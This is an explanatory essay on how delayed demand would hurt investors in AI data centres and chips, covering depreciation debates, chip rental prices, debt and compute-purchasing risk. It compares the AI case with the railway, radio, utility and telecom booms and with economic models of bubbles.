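For some investments, a delay postpones the payments without reducing them. If a contract pays out only once a service opens, a two-year delay moves every payment back by two years. At a 10% discount rate, a contract that would be worth 100 without the delay is then worth 100/1.10², or 82.6.

| Investment costing 100 | Cash a year | Value if demand is two years late | Loss |
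|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts 5 years and ages while it waits | 26.4 | 54 | 46 |
| Lasts 30 years and ages while it waits | 10.6 | 82 | 18 |
| All cash comes two years later | Any pattern | 83 | 17 |

Waiting alone lowers the value by 17 in every row. Ageing lowers it by another 28 for the 5-year asset but only 1 for the 30-year asset, which still has 28 years of use left. To make up for the delay, the 5-year asset would have to earn 84% more than planned in each of its remaining years, compared with 23% more for the 30-year asset.

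A delay in demand therefore costs the owners of railway track and cable ducts, the pipes that carry cables under streets, much less than it costs the owners of chips. Owners of steel mills and rail track wrote them off over 40 to 45 years, according to Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, whose work Tully (2026) describes in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) use a discounted cash flow model to estimate how much revenue AI needs. They think this revenue has to come quickly partly because chips have short lives.

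A data centre contains both kinds of asset. Suppose chips make up 60% of its cost and last 5 years, while the building and its power connection last 30. A two-year delay then costs the company about 35 of every 100 invested. If the company finishes the building first and buys chips only when customers appear, the delay costs it about 7, but it has no chips to serve customers who come on time.

These examples assume that the investment only just breaks even, but a more profitable one can survive a long delay. The accounting study *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimated, with a wide margin of error, that an AI data centre could pay for itself in about a year at the on-demand rental prices of October 2025. If a chip earned its full cost every year for five years, the income from the last three years alone would be worth about twice that cost. But on-demand prices would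 probably fall if customers arrived two years late.

Trained models lose value faster than chips. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stopped serving a model version after a median of 16 months, so if customers arrived two years late, most versions would already have been retired. Some of the investment would survive because developers carry what they have learned into later models, but the researchers estimate that this accumulated capability loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year.

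### How long can an AI chip earn money?

Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. As Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to its owner's reported expenses if the owner expects it to last four years, and $5,000 a year if the owner expects eight. The hyperscalers used to depreciate their servers over three or four years and now do so over five or six, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026).

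Two of these companies changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions in 2025. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its profit by $2.59 billion, according to the research company Hudson Labs.

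Changing the estimate doesn't change what the chips can earn. But an investor who valued Meta at 20 times its annual profit and overlooked the change would think the company was worth about $52 billion more than under the old estimate.

The investor Michael Burry thinks chips should be written off over two or three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to the National Law Review. Brightman also puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. In the figures he cites, an Nvidia H100 chip earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

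If the 5-year asset in the example lasted only three years, it would be worth 66 instead of 100. If customers also arrived two years late, it would earn money for only one year and be worth 20.

Chips rarely wear out that quickly. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* attributes short chip lives to heat and electrical stress, but the replacement records that Zeoli (2026) collected in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* suggest that chips last longer. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced fewer than 1% of the AI chips a year. Google kept its P100 chips in service until nine years after their launch.

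Newer chips are the bigger threat. Princeton CITP reports that Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100. When electricity is scarce, an old chip uses power that a new one could use to do several times as much work. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the return its investors want. But an owner who has already paid for a chip has reason to keep it running as long as it brings in more than it costs to run, unless a better chip could take its place, so even a chip that was a bad purchase can be worth keeping for years.

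Rents are a more direct test of what old chips can earn, and at the end of 2025 they supported the critics' view. The rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.10, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). Rents rose again in 2026. SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry, reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen 40% from its low in October 2025. According to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report, the hourly rent was $3.28 on September 7, 2026, up 22% in a month, as companies that couldn't get enough newer chips turned to older ones.

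The H100 had been on sale for four years by then, so a life of two or three years looks too short for chips bought at its launch. In mid-October, the rent was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The even older A100, released in 2020, also found customers. Ornn, a company that sells data on chip rents, reports in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that customers were renting 74% of the A100s on offer in March 2026 and 90% in September, while the rent rose 20%. Low rents help old chips compete. For one open-weight model, computing a million tokens of output cost 12 cents on an A100 and 27 cents on an H100 with the chips in full use, though the two measurements came from different set-ups.

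Resale prices are harder to interpret. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that H100s have kept nearly 80% of their original value and that A100s have kept most of theirs. But *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building AI systems from second-hand chips, found A100s on eBay in March 2026 for $1,900, 84% below the original price. Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips are sold and that their prices swing with shortages and gluts. Even the eBay price fits a six-year life fairly well, because a company that bought an A100 at its release and wrote it off evenly over six years would have written off about 97% of its cost by March 2026.

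The companies' estimate that chips stay useful for five or six years therefore looks more plausible than the critics' two or three, but the chips may earn most of their money early. Ornn's estimates of long-term rents imply that Nvidia's newer B200 will rent for only about 31% of its current rental price in the fourth and fifth years of a contract. These are analysts' estimates, and nobody is obliged to trade at them.

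A delay costs more when an asset earns most of its money early. Suppose the 5-year asset earns 44.7 in its first year and 30% less in each year after that. It still breaks even if demand arrives on time, but a two-year delay now costs 66 instead of 46.

High rents during a shortage also can't show how long chips would earn money in a slump. If AI demand came late, new chips would sit idle, and customers would have little reason to rent old ones. So a delay that cost owners their first two years of revenue could also shorten the chips' useful lives.

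Cooper doesn't think assuming a long life for chips is evidence of dishonest accounting. Companies can reasonably plan to keep the same chip for different lengths of time, and a company that overestimates a chip's life has to report the cost later. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that an old chip can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment earned too little.

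### Why growth shares fall furthest

A company can keep growing quickly while its shares lose a large part of their value. Suppose its annual revenue is $10 billion, and investors expect it to reach $100 billion in five years. They then learn that it will take ten. If they want a return of 12% a year, that $100 billion of revenue is worth

in five years: $100 billion ÷ 1.12⁵ = $56.7 billion today

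in ten years: $100 billion ÷ 1.12¹⁰ = $32.2 billion today

The later revenue is worth 43% less, even though the company still grows tenfold. Its revenue would rise by about 26% a year instead of 58%, though most companies would be very happy with 26%. If all the profits investors expected after that point also come five years later, they are worth 43% less too, and the company earns less in the years between.

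Highly priced growth shares fall most when growth is delayed, because more of their price depends on profits far in the future. Suppose two shares each cost $100. Buyers of the first are paying $80 for the existing business and $20 for expected growth. Buyers of the second are paying $10 for the existing business and $90 for expected growth. If the growth comes five years late, the first share falls to about $91 and the second to about $61.

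Investors may also decide that a company that has missed one forecast is riskier than they thought. If they now want a return of 14% a year instead of 12%, the $100 billion of revenue in ten years is worth $27 billion today, 52% less than their original estimate. They may also suspect that the market is smaller than they believed, because it is hard to tell a slow start from a small market using early sales. The share price can fall to reflect all of this on the day investors change their minds, years before the missing revenue was due.

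The same arithmetic works in reverse when growth comes early.

### When debts come due first

An owner with no debts can wait for as long as the asset keeps its value, but a borrower has to make payments on fixed dates.

Suppose a company builds a network for 100 that lasts 30 years and should earn 14 a year. If customers come two years late, the network's future earnings are still worth 108 at a 10% discount rate, so it was worth building. But the company borrowed 70 at 8% interest, so it owes 5.6 a year before it has any customers. If it has only 5 in the bank, it can't make the first interest payment, whereas 12 would have covered both years.

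This company may be unable to borrow the money it needs to keep going, even though its network is worth more than its debt, because lenders can't tell whether customers are two years late or never coming. Other companies in the same industry are probably asking for money at the same time, and a new lender will want a higher interest rate or a claim that ranks ahead of the old debts. The original shareholders can lose everything while the network passes to a new owner who paid much less for it.

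Even patient lenders may lose money on chips. If the owner of the 5-year asset borrowed 60 of the 100 it cost, a two-year delay would leave the owner with chips worth 54 and a debt of 60. The owner of the 30-year asset would have the same debt but an asset still worth 82. A lender can give that owner more time and expect to be repaid, but the chips lose value every year the lender waits.

### How much computing should a fast-growing company buy?

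Dario Amodei's bankruptcy warning to Patel in February 2026 shows that a company can survive little delay if it orders computing on the assumption that tenfold growth will continue. In his example, Anthropic orders $5 trillion of computing, at $1 trillion a year for five years starting at the end of 2027. The table compares the yearly bill with Anthropic's revenue on three growth paths.

| Growth in revenue | Annual rate at end of 2026 | Annual rate at end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion of computing |
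|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, on time | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Fivefold growth would be extraordinary for almost any company, but here it would cover only a quarter of the bill. Amodei says trillions in revenue might lag the technology by anywhere from one year to five. That four-year spread is wider than the two-year delay that costs the owner of a 5-year asset almost half its value.

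His example is extreme because the company commits all its expected revenue to computing, so even $800 billion of revenue would bankrupt it. He also gave Patel a more moderate example, again in round numbers. A company buys $100 billion of computing a year and uses half to serve customers and half for research. The half that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would buy about $667 billion of computing. Revenue of $800 billion would cover that bill, but revenue of $250 billion still wouldn't.

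The same example also shows what happens when a company buys too little. The computing bill is fixed at $100 billion, and demand determines how much of that computing is left for research:

| Demand | Computing that serves customers | Computing left for research | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what the company expected | $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | Loss of $25 billion |
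| As expected | $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | Profit of $50 billion |
| Half as much again | $75 billion | $25 billion | $225 billion | Profit of $125 billion |

A company that underestimates demand makes more money that year but has less computing power left to train its next model. If demand is more than twice what it expected, it has to turn customers away even if it stops all research. Either could lose the company money in a market where customers quickly move to better models. Amodei said that a profit in this industry can therefore mean that a company underestimated demand, and a loss can mean that it overestimated demand.

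Patel doubted that caution fitted Amodei's forecasts. He said that if something like a country of geniuses in a data centre was one to three years away, it would be worth buying $5 trillion of computing to run it. Even if existing companies were slow to use it, the AI could start its own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of computing a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there would be some gain, but said it wasn't enough to risk bankruptcy if the technology came a year late. He added that the world couldn't yet produce computing on the largest scale Patel had in mind.

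Amodei's caution makes sense because a company can more easily survive buying too little computing than too much. A company with too little can raise its prices, limit how much each customer uses, or pay extra to rent more at short notice. It may lose customers for good, but it still has revenue. A company with too much can try to rent out the surplus, but if AI revenue is late across the whole industry, its competitors will be doing the same and rental prices will fall.

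Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough to serve customers if growth was strong, but not if revenue kept growing tenfold a year. He thought its healthy margins and its business customers, who are less fickle than consumers, gave it some protection against a mistake. He also said that some competitors, which he didn't name, didn't seem to understand the risks they were taking. He had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look more prudent than its rivals. Amazon planned capital expenditure of $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion, according to Ma's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, both have large profits from other businesses to fall back on.

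## What happened to investors in earlier technology booms?

Investors who bought near the top of the best-known technology booms lost heavily, even though the technologies succeeded. British railway shares fell by about two-thirds after 1845, shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) fell by 98% after 1929, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 78% after 2000. Railway and telecom companies had built for far more demand than they got. Radio and electricity spread quickly, but shares in those industries crashed because investors had paid too much and some companies had borrowed too much.

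### Britain's railways in the 1840s

Britain's railway network grew tenfold between 1833 and 1843, to about 2,000 miles. Investors then set out to expand it tenfold again in half a dozen years. Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845, and in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) estimates that investors were in effect counting on £60 million by about 1852. They published no such forecast, but 20,000 miles of track earning the £3,000 a mile that many of them hoped for gives the same total. That revenue would have equaled more than a tenth of the British economy.

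Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. It had grown by about 14% a year, when investors needed 39%.

Investors in the 1840s had better forecasts available. In the 1830s, railway companies had sent out "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving by road and canal, and their estimates had proved very accurate. By the 1840s the traffic takers' forecasts were too high, but investors thought them too cautious. Official forecasts put profits on the new lines at only about 7% of the money invested, compared with 10% to 15% for the lines of the 1830s.

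Several moderate errors then combined. According to Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, promoters told investors that an average mile would cost £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year. They expected running costs to take 40% of revenue. In practice, running costs took about half, revenue was 30% to 40% lower than forecast, and construction cost at least 50% more. In round numbers, the yearly return on a mile of track was

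promised: £2,000 × 60% ÷ £20,000 = 6%

delivered: £1,300 × 50% ÷ £30,000 = 2.2%

The shortfall in revenue alone would have cut the return only to 3.9%.

Investors could not easily back out, because they usually paid a 10% deposit on new shares and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. Spending therefore peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. It reached £44 million, not far below the national government's budget of about £50 million. Companies finished many lines they no longer wanted because a finished line would at least earn a little.

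The best-known index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë, who had put most of a small inheritance into one railway, wrote that her £50 shares had once reached £120 and now stood at £20. Many people blamed the losses on fraud, especially after the railway magnate George Hudson admitted to false accounts in 1849. Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them, since construction was just as expensive after the crash, when investors were watching much more closely.

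### Were railway investors irrational?

The economist Gareth Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, thinks investors were short-sighted but otherwise sensible. He compared railway share prices with those of banks, docks, canals and other companies in each of 417 weeks. Judged only by current dividends and risk, railways looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks. They looked overpriced in none once he allowed for actual dividend growth over the next two years, but in 41 when he took account of six years of dividends. Investors had foreseen dividends over the next two years fairly well but missed the fall that followed.

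A simple rule in an investment guide of 1845 shows how this could happen. If money elsewhere earned 4%, a railway paying a dividend of 6% was worth £150 for every £100 of capital, assuming the dividend lasted. Established railways were paying 7.3% on average in July 1847, which by this rule made them worth about £183. At the end of 1850 they paid 2.9%, which made them worth about £73, or 60% less. Their share prices fell 57% between August 1845 and the end of 1850.

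Campbell had gone further in an earlier paper, *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (2010), which concluded that railway shares had not been in a bubble in the economic sense. His results are good evidence against a craze for railway shares in particular, but weaker evidence that the shares were worth their price, because a railway's fundamental value depends on decades of dividends.

Whether investors could have foreseen the fall in dividends depends on what caused it. Campbell points out that nobody in the summer of 1845 could have predicted the potato blight of that autumn or the financial crisis of 1847. But traffic kept growing through both. Between 1847 and 1850, receipts at the ten largest railways rose 44% while their mileage rose 110%, so they earned almost a third less per mile. Overbuilding was therefore probably the larger cause, and Parliament's approvals had made its scale public.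 Parliament authorised 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

Odlyzko considers the evidence conclusive only from the middle of 1846. Investors who bought at the peak a year earlier had a better excuse than those who kept their shares through 1846, when prices were still fairly high and anyone could add up the railway mileage.

Experience did not protect investors in the British Railway Mania. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined Parliament's lists of people who had promised money to new railways. Women and clergymen, traditionally seen as the mania's victims, promised 1.2% of the capital, while merchants promised 31%. The top 4% of investors promised half. Directors and other insiders did no better than other experienced investors. But the lists name only the original subscribers,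 some of whom may have sold to less experienced people at the peak.

An investor who bought shares in established railways at the start of 1843 and collected dividends until the end of 1850 roughly broke even, while one who bought at the peak lost 44%. Prices recovered from their low, but in 1855 the *Economist* still wrote that the railways were an honour to the country but "commercially, they are great failures". Many bondholders and preference shareholders, who were paid before ordinary shareholders, did well.

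Passengers and shippers got a network that had nearly tripled in length in six years. By 1905 railways in Britain and Ireland were taking in £109 million a year. The British network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, which was roughly the size investors in the 1840s had expected, but about seventy years later than they had expected it.

### Radio in the 1920s

American sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929, according to Bryan Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*. Sales grew about 46% a year. RCA, the leading company, sold radios and owned the NBC broadcasting network. Shread (2001), in *More Lessons Of History*, reports that RCA's shares rose more than a hundredfold between 1923 and 1929 and at their peak cost 72 times the company's annual earnings per share.

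Suppose an investor paid that price, wanted a return of 10% a year and expected the shares to trade at a more ordinary 15 times earnings after ten years. Leaving out dividends, RCA's earnings would have had to multiply by

(72 ÷ 15) × 1.10¹⁰ = 12.5

That means growth of 29% a year for a decade, in a market that new companies were crowding into.

RCA's shares fell from $114.75 in September 1929 to about $2.50 in May 1932, and Shread writes that they did not regain their old price until 1966. Smaller companies did worse. Kolster Radio, which made receivers, rose from $10 to $95 a share in two years, then fell below $1 and went bankrupt in 1930.

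The Depression was partly to blame, but so was radio manufacturers' reliance on selling sets. The trade magazine Radio Today put American radio sales at $600 million in 1929 and about $130 million in 1932, a fall of 78%. (Its 1929 figure is lower than Taylor's, probably because it covers less equipment.) Sales fell this far even though the share of households with a radio nearly doubled over the 1930s, because families who already had a set could keep listening without paying anyone.

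RCA used its expensive shares to buy the Victor Talking Machine Company, the largest American maker of phonographs. It paid $150 million in shares, a price Wall Street thought much too high, according to Time's *The General*. Victor's owners bore the loss if they kept the shares, while RCA got a factory where it could make radios. RCA later became a leader in television.

Investors in the 1920s were also responding to real inventions. Using data from 1910 to 1939, Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, found that investors valued companies' patentable inventions much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s and took the inventions' quality into account. He concluded that innovation was an important cause of the late-1920s rise in share prices. The crash did not significantly lower the value of this knowledge relative to physical assets such as factories.

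This makes it unlikely that investors suddenly realised in 1929 that they had been wrong about technology. They could still have overpaid for both inventions and factories. The finance scholar Harold Bierman argues that most shares were not obviously overpriced in 1929, though he makes an exception for electric utilities. Large industrial companies traded at about 15 times their yearly earnings, and profits were rising fast.

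### Electric utilities in the 1920s

American power companies almost doubled their generating capacity between 1922 and 1930, and people used the electricity. But regulators limited how much utilities could earn on the money they invested, so fast growth earned shareholders much less than it would have in an unregulated industry.

In 1929, the shares of five large utilities reached more than three times the value of the companies' net assets, even though regulators limited what utilities could earn on their assets. Suppose a utility had invested $100 a share, and regulators let it earn 8%, or $8 a year. If investors also wanted 8%, the share would be worth about $100. At $330 a share, an investor would earn only 2.4% a year. Building more power stations wouldn't help much, because each additional $100 invested would also earn about $8. Utilities could sometimes earn more than the limit for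 a while, but a price this high made sense only if regulators allowed the higher earnings for many years.

On October 11, 1929, the Massachusetts regulator refused to let Boston's Edison company split its shares. A split wouldn't have changed the company's value, but the regulator also said the shares weren't worth their price and that customers were paying too much. New York was already reviewing how it regulated utilities. Utility shares fell 55% between the end of September and the end of November, compared with 48% for industrial companies and 32% for railways. Bierman thinks the bad news about regulation set off the wider crash, although investors had several other worries that month.

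Debt made the losses much larger. Many investors owned shares in holding companies, whose main assets were shares in power companies or in other holding companies, and each layer borrowed money. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) reports that the Chicago utility magnate Samuel Insull controlled more than $500 million of assets with less than $30 million of his own capital.

A simplified version has three layers. A power company has assets of 100 and debts of 50, so its shares are worth 50. A holding company buys all of them with 25 of borrowed money and 25 from shareholders. A second holding company buys that company's shares with 12.5 borrowed and 12.5 from shareholders. If the power company's assets then lose a tenth of their value:

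| | Value of shares before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| First holding company | 25 | 15 | 40% |
| Second holding company | 12.5 | 2.5 | 80% |

When a *Forbes* reporter asked Insull about this danger, he called a disastrous slump for electric utilities "practically inconceivable". After the crash, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into receivership or bankruptcy, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission Historical Society. Time's *Shaken Empire (Cont'd)* reported that Insull's operating companies in Chicago, meanwhile, were earning nearly as much as ever.

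People who held Insull's securities until 1946 lost an estimated $638 million, or 24% of the securities' value, not counting missed interest and dividends (Arthur Taylor, *Losses to the Public in The Insull Collapse*, 1962). Almost all the losses were in holding companies and investment trusts. In 1935 Congress passed a law that broke up the largest holding companies, and regional utilities kept running the power stations.

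### The internet and telecom boom

In the late 1990s, telecom executives often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. The faster rate had been roughly right in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating it after growth had slowed. The difference compounds quickly:

| Growth in traffic after | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
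|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | About 2,000 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | About 310,000 times | 32 times |

In May 2000, Mike O'Dell of UUNET, the internet arm of the telecom company WorldCom, was still predicting at least millionfold growth over the next five years.

Odlyzko estimates that American companies spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance fibre networks. Several laid cable along the same routes. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light, each carrying its own data, down one strand of glass, so a company could add a lot of capacity without laying more cable. By about 2001, the industry was using only a few per cent of its fibre's potential capacity.

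Prices fell sharply as a result. A carrier whose traffic doubled in a year while its price fell by 60% would have 20% less revenue and the same debts.

Equipment makers made demand look stronger than it was by lending their customers money. Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. A young telecom company could borrow from Lucent to buy its switches, and Lucent could report the sale as revenue. If the customer failed, Lucent lost the money it had lent. One of these customers, Winstar, went bankrupt in 2001, and its main assets sold for about $43 million.

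Global Crossing, which had built undersea and long-distance cables, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, after admitting to huge accounting fraud. New owners had paid so little for the networks that they could charge low prices and still profit, and cheap capacity later helped internet video spread.

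Internet companies had real customers, but investors had to guess how much each customer would eventually be worth. In February 2000, they valued a customer of the web portal Yahoo! at three times as much as a customer of Amazon, according to the book *Bubbles and Crashes*. They reasoned that online advertising would be more profitable than online retail. They were right, but Google won most of the search advertising market, and the public could not buy its shares until 2004.

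The Nasdaq fell from 5,049 in March 2000 to 1,114 in October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until April 2015. Cisco, which made the routers that direct internet traffic, survived the crash. It was highly profitable and had almost no debt, and its yearly revenue fell from $22 billion to $19 billion before reaching $40 billion by 2010. But investors in 2000 had paid well over 100 times its earnings for its shares, which fell by almost 90% and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

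Amazon was losing money in 2000, and its shares fell even further than Cisco's, by 94%. It had raised almost $700 million by selling bonds in Europe just before the crash, which gave it time to become profitable. Its revenue rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $24.5 billion in 2009, when its shares passed their 1999 peak. Cisco was much safer than Amazon in 2000, but Amazon's market had far more room to grow. Few people could have picked Amazon with confidence at the time, and many other online retailers, including the toy seller eToys, went bankrupt.

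### Why some owners lost more than others

| Boom | What investors counted on | What demand did | Fall in share prices | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | Revenue up tenfold by about 1852 | Revenue up 2.5-fold | 64% | Partial; still poor investments in 1855 |
| Radio, 1920s (RCA) | Years of very fast profit growth | Sales up 14-fold in seven years, then down 78% in three | 98% | 1966 |
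| Electric utilities, 1920s | Profits above what regulators would allow | Capacity almost doubled in eight years | 55% in two months | Insull's investors still down 24% in 1946 |
| Internet and telecom, 1990s | Traffic doubling every 100 days | Traffic doubling about once a year | 78% (Nasdaq) | 2015 |

The worst forecasts did not always lead to the worst losses. Telecom companies overestimated three years of traffic growth about 250-fold, while railway investors overestimated revenue fourfold. RCA's investors lost more than either group, although they made no comparable mistake about demand for radios. They had bought shares at a price that only uninterrupted good years could justify, and the Depression brought several bad ones.

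Whether investors still had a stake when demand recovered depended on how much their company had borrowed. Insull's power companies and Global Crossing's cables kept working, but many of their investors lost their stakes. Most railway companies survived because they had raised much of their money from shareholders, who had no right to be repaid. Those shareholders kept their claim on later growth, though many waited a long time for a decent return.

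Competition also made a large difference. Railways built rival lines between the same towns, and carriers laid cables between the same cities, so they had to share the traffic. Carriers also had to cut their prices. Local power companies usually had no rival, which helps explain why they earned steady profits even as their parent companies failed.

Railway track, power stations and fibre last for decades, so demand had time to catch up. But a long life mainly benefits whoever owns the asset when customers arrive, and for fibre that was often someone who had bought it out of bankruptcy.

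The telephone took far longer than any of these technologies to become common, but it had no comparable crash. Patents protected the Bell company from competition until the 1890s, and it could add exchanges and lines one town at a time as people signed up, whereas a railway earned little until a whole line was open.

The telephone business became riskier once competitors arrived. AT&T borrowed heavily to expand against them, and when it had trouble selling its bonds in 1907, its bankers installed a new president. Its shares fell by more than three-quarters between 1929 and 1932, along with the rest of the market. But the company did not need fast growth to survive, and it kept paying its dividend of $9 a share throughout the Depression, even as households gave up their telephones.

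### Famous booms are a selected sample

These episodes are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often a technology boom leads to a crash. Britain's railway boom of the 1830s turned out better. In *This time is different* (2010), Odlyzko describes it as huge and wildly speculative, with investment equivalent, as a share of the economy, to about $2 trillion in the United States when he wrote. Share prices fell in 1837, and critics said the railways would never pay, but within a few years the lines were open and most investors had done well.

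That success helped cause the disaster of the 1840s. Investors had seen critics proved wrong and falling prices recover, so when prices started to fall in 1845, many expected them to recover again.

Even large failures can be forgotten. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, describes a third British railway boom that few people now remember, though it added about as much track as the one in the 1840s. A fairer sample would start with inventions instead of crashes. Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2014) did this in *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles*, listing 16 major innovations in Britain and the United States and following the shares of the companies that sold them.

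Lists of famous booms also leave out markets that investors underestimated. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 800,000 mobile phone subscribers in the United States by 2000, but there were more than 100 million. By then AT&T had bought McCaw, a more optimistic mobile phone company, for over $11 billion.

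## Does slow adoption cause bubbles?

Slow adoption can't cause a bubble on its own, because investors who expect a long wait will pay less. A bubble also needs investors who underestimate the wait, or who knowingly overpay because they hope to sell at a higher price. Slow revenue helps both kinds keep buying, since it can take years to find out who was right. But the riskiest technologies are probably those that spread quickly while nobody knows who will profit from them.

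### When investors expect the delay

Suppose a share will pay $1,000 in ten years and nothing before then. Investors who know this and want a return of 10% a year will pay $386. The price then climbs 10% a year until the money arrives, and nobody has overpaid. If investors instead expect the money in five years, they will pay $621, which is 61% too much. If they expect it in fifteen years, they will pay only $239, so the share is underpriced.

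The example shows that late revenue doesn't by itself lead to high prices. The usual worry is that investors and builders act as though revenue will come sooner than it does, owners run out of time, and values fall. For that to happen, something other than the delay has to make investors too optimistic. They can also be too pessimistic, as McKinsey was about mobile phones.

A long wait does make optimism more expensive. In each row below, investors expect the money in half the time it actually takes:

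| Actual wait | Expected wait | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 10% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 61% |
| 20 years | 10 years | 159% |

If investors always expected the money two years too early, they would overpay by 21% no matter how long the wait was. Slow technologies are therefore more prone to overpricing only if investors' errors grow with the length of the wait. That seems likely, but it is hard to measure.

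Investors in American shares may have foreseen a long delay in the 1970s. The stock market's value fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for about ten years. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, argue that investors realised information technology was coming and that existing companies weren't ready for it. Those companies lost value immediately. The companies that would replace them were still small and private, or didn't exist yet, so their value didn't appear in the stock market until much later. Microsoft, for example, first sold shares to the public in 1986.

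Jovanovic (2000) reports in *Technology and the Stock Market* that companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996. In the crash of 1973 and 1974, shares fell furthest in industries that used a lot of information technology. Industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others, which counts against the rise in oil prices as an explanation.

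This account requires remarkable foresight from investors. Intel had developed only its second computer chip by late 1972, and they would have had to see the chip's importance more than ten years ahead. But if they did even partly foresee it, the long wait for a new technology coincided with unusually low share prices.

### A boom and crash without mistakes

Share prices can rise and fall as they do in a bubble even if investors make no mistakes, according to Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*. Their model has a large old economy and a tiny new one, which uses a newly invented technology. It works like this:

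1. Nobody knows whether the technology would raise or lower productivity. Switching the whole economy to it immediately would be too risky, so a few small companies try it first.
2. Investors watch these companies' results and revise their estimate of the technology's productivity.
3. After eight years, the old economy decides whether to switch. The switch is expensive and nobody can undo it, so the expected gain has to be large.
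4. Good results before the decision raise the small companies' share prices, because investors expect higher profits.
5. Good results also make the switch more likely. If it happens, everybody's wealth will depend on the technology, and investors will want a higher return for taking that risk. This pushes share prices down.

The effect on profits is stronger at first, when a switch is still unlikely, but the effect on risk grows as the decision approaches, so prices rise and then fall.

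While a new technology is a small part of the economy, uncertainty about it raises share prices. A company certain to grow by 10% a year will be 2.6 times its present size in ten years. A company equally likely to grow by 0% or 20% a year for the whole decade will be 3.6 times its present size on average, because fast growth compounds. If the company fails, an investor who owns many other shares loses little. Once the whole economy uses the technology, its failure would also reduce the value of the investor's other shares.

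In the model, uncertainty multiplies the price of a new-economy share by

e^(½A²s²) if the old economy never switches

e^(½A²(1 − 2γ)s²) once it has switched

Here s measures the remaining uncertainty about the technology's productivity, A grows with the number of years left in the model, and γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk. In the researchers' main settings, s is about 0.035 and A is about 18 at the time of the decision, and γ is 4. With these values, uncertainty raises the price by about 22% if the economy doesn't switch and lowers it by about 75% if it does. A company with the same expected profits is therefore worth about 80% less if the economy switches than if it doesn't.

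Investors in the model don't expect a crash. In Pástor and Veronesi's 50,000 simulations, investors on average earned the returns they expected. Only about 2% of the simulations ended in a switch to the new technology, and the rise and fall in stock prices appears when we look at those separately. Historians make a similar selection when they study only technologies that became important. Since prices in the model are fair throughout, most economists wouldn't call the pattern a bubble.

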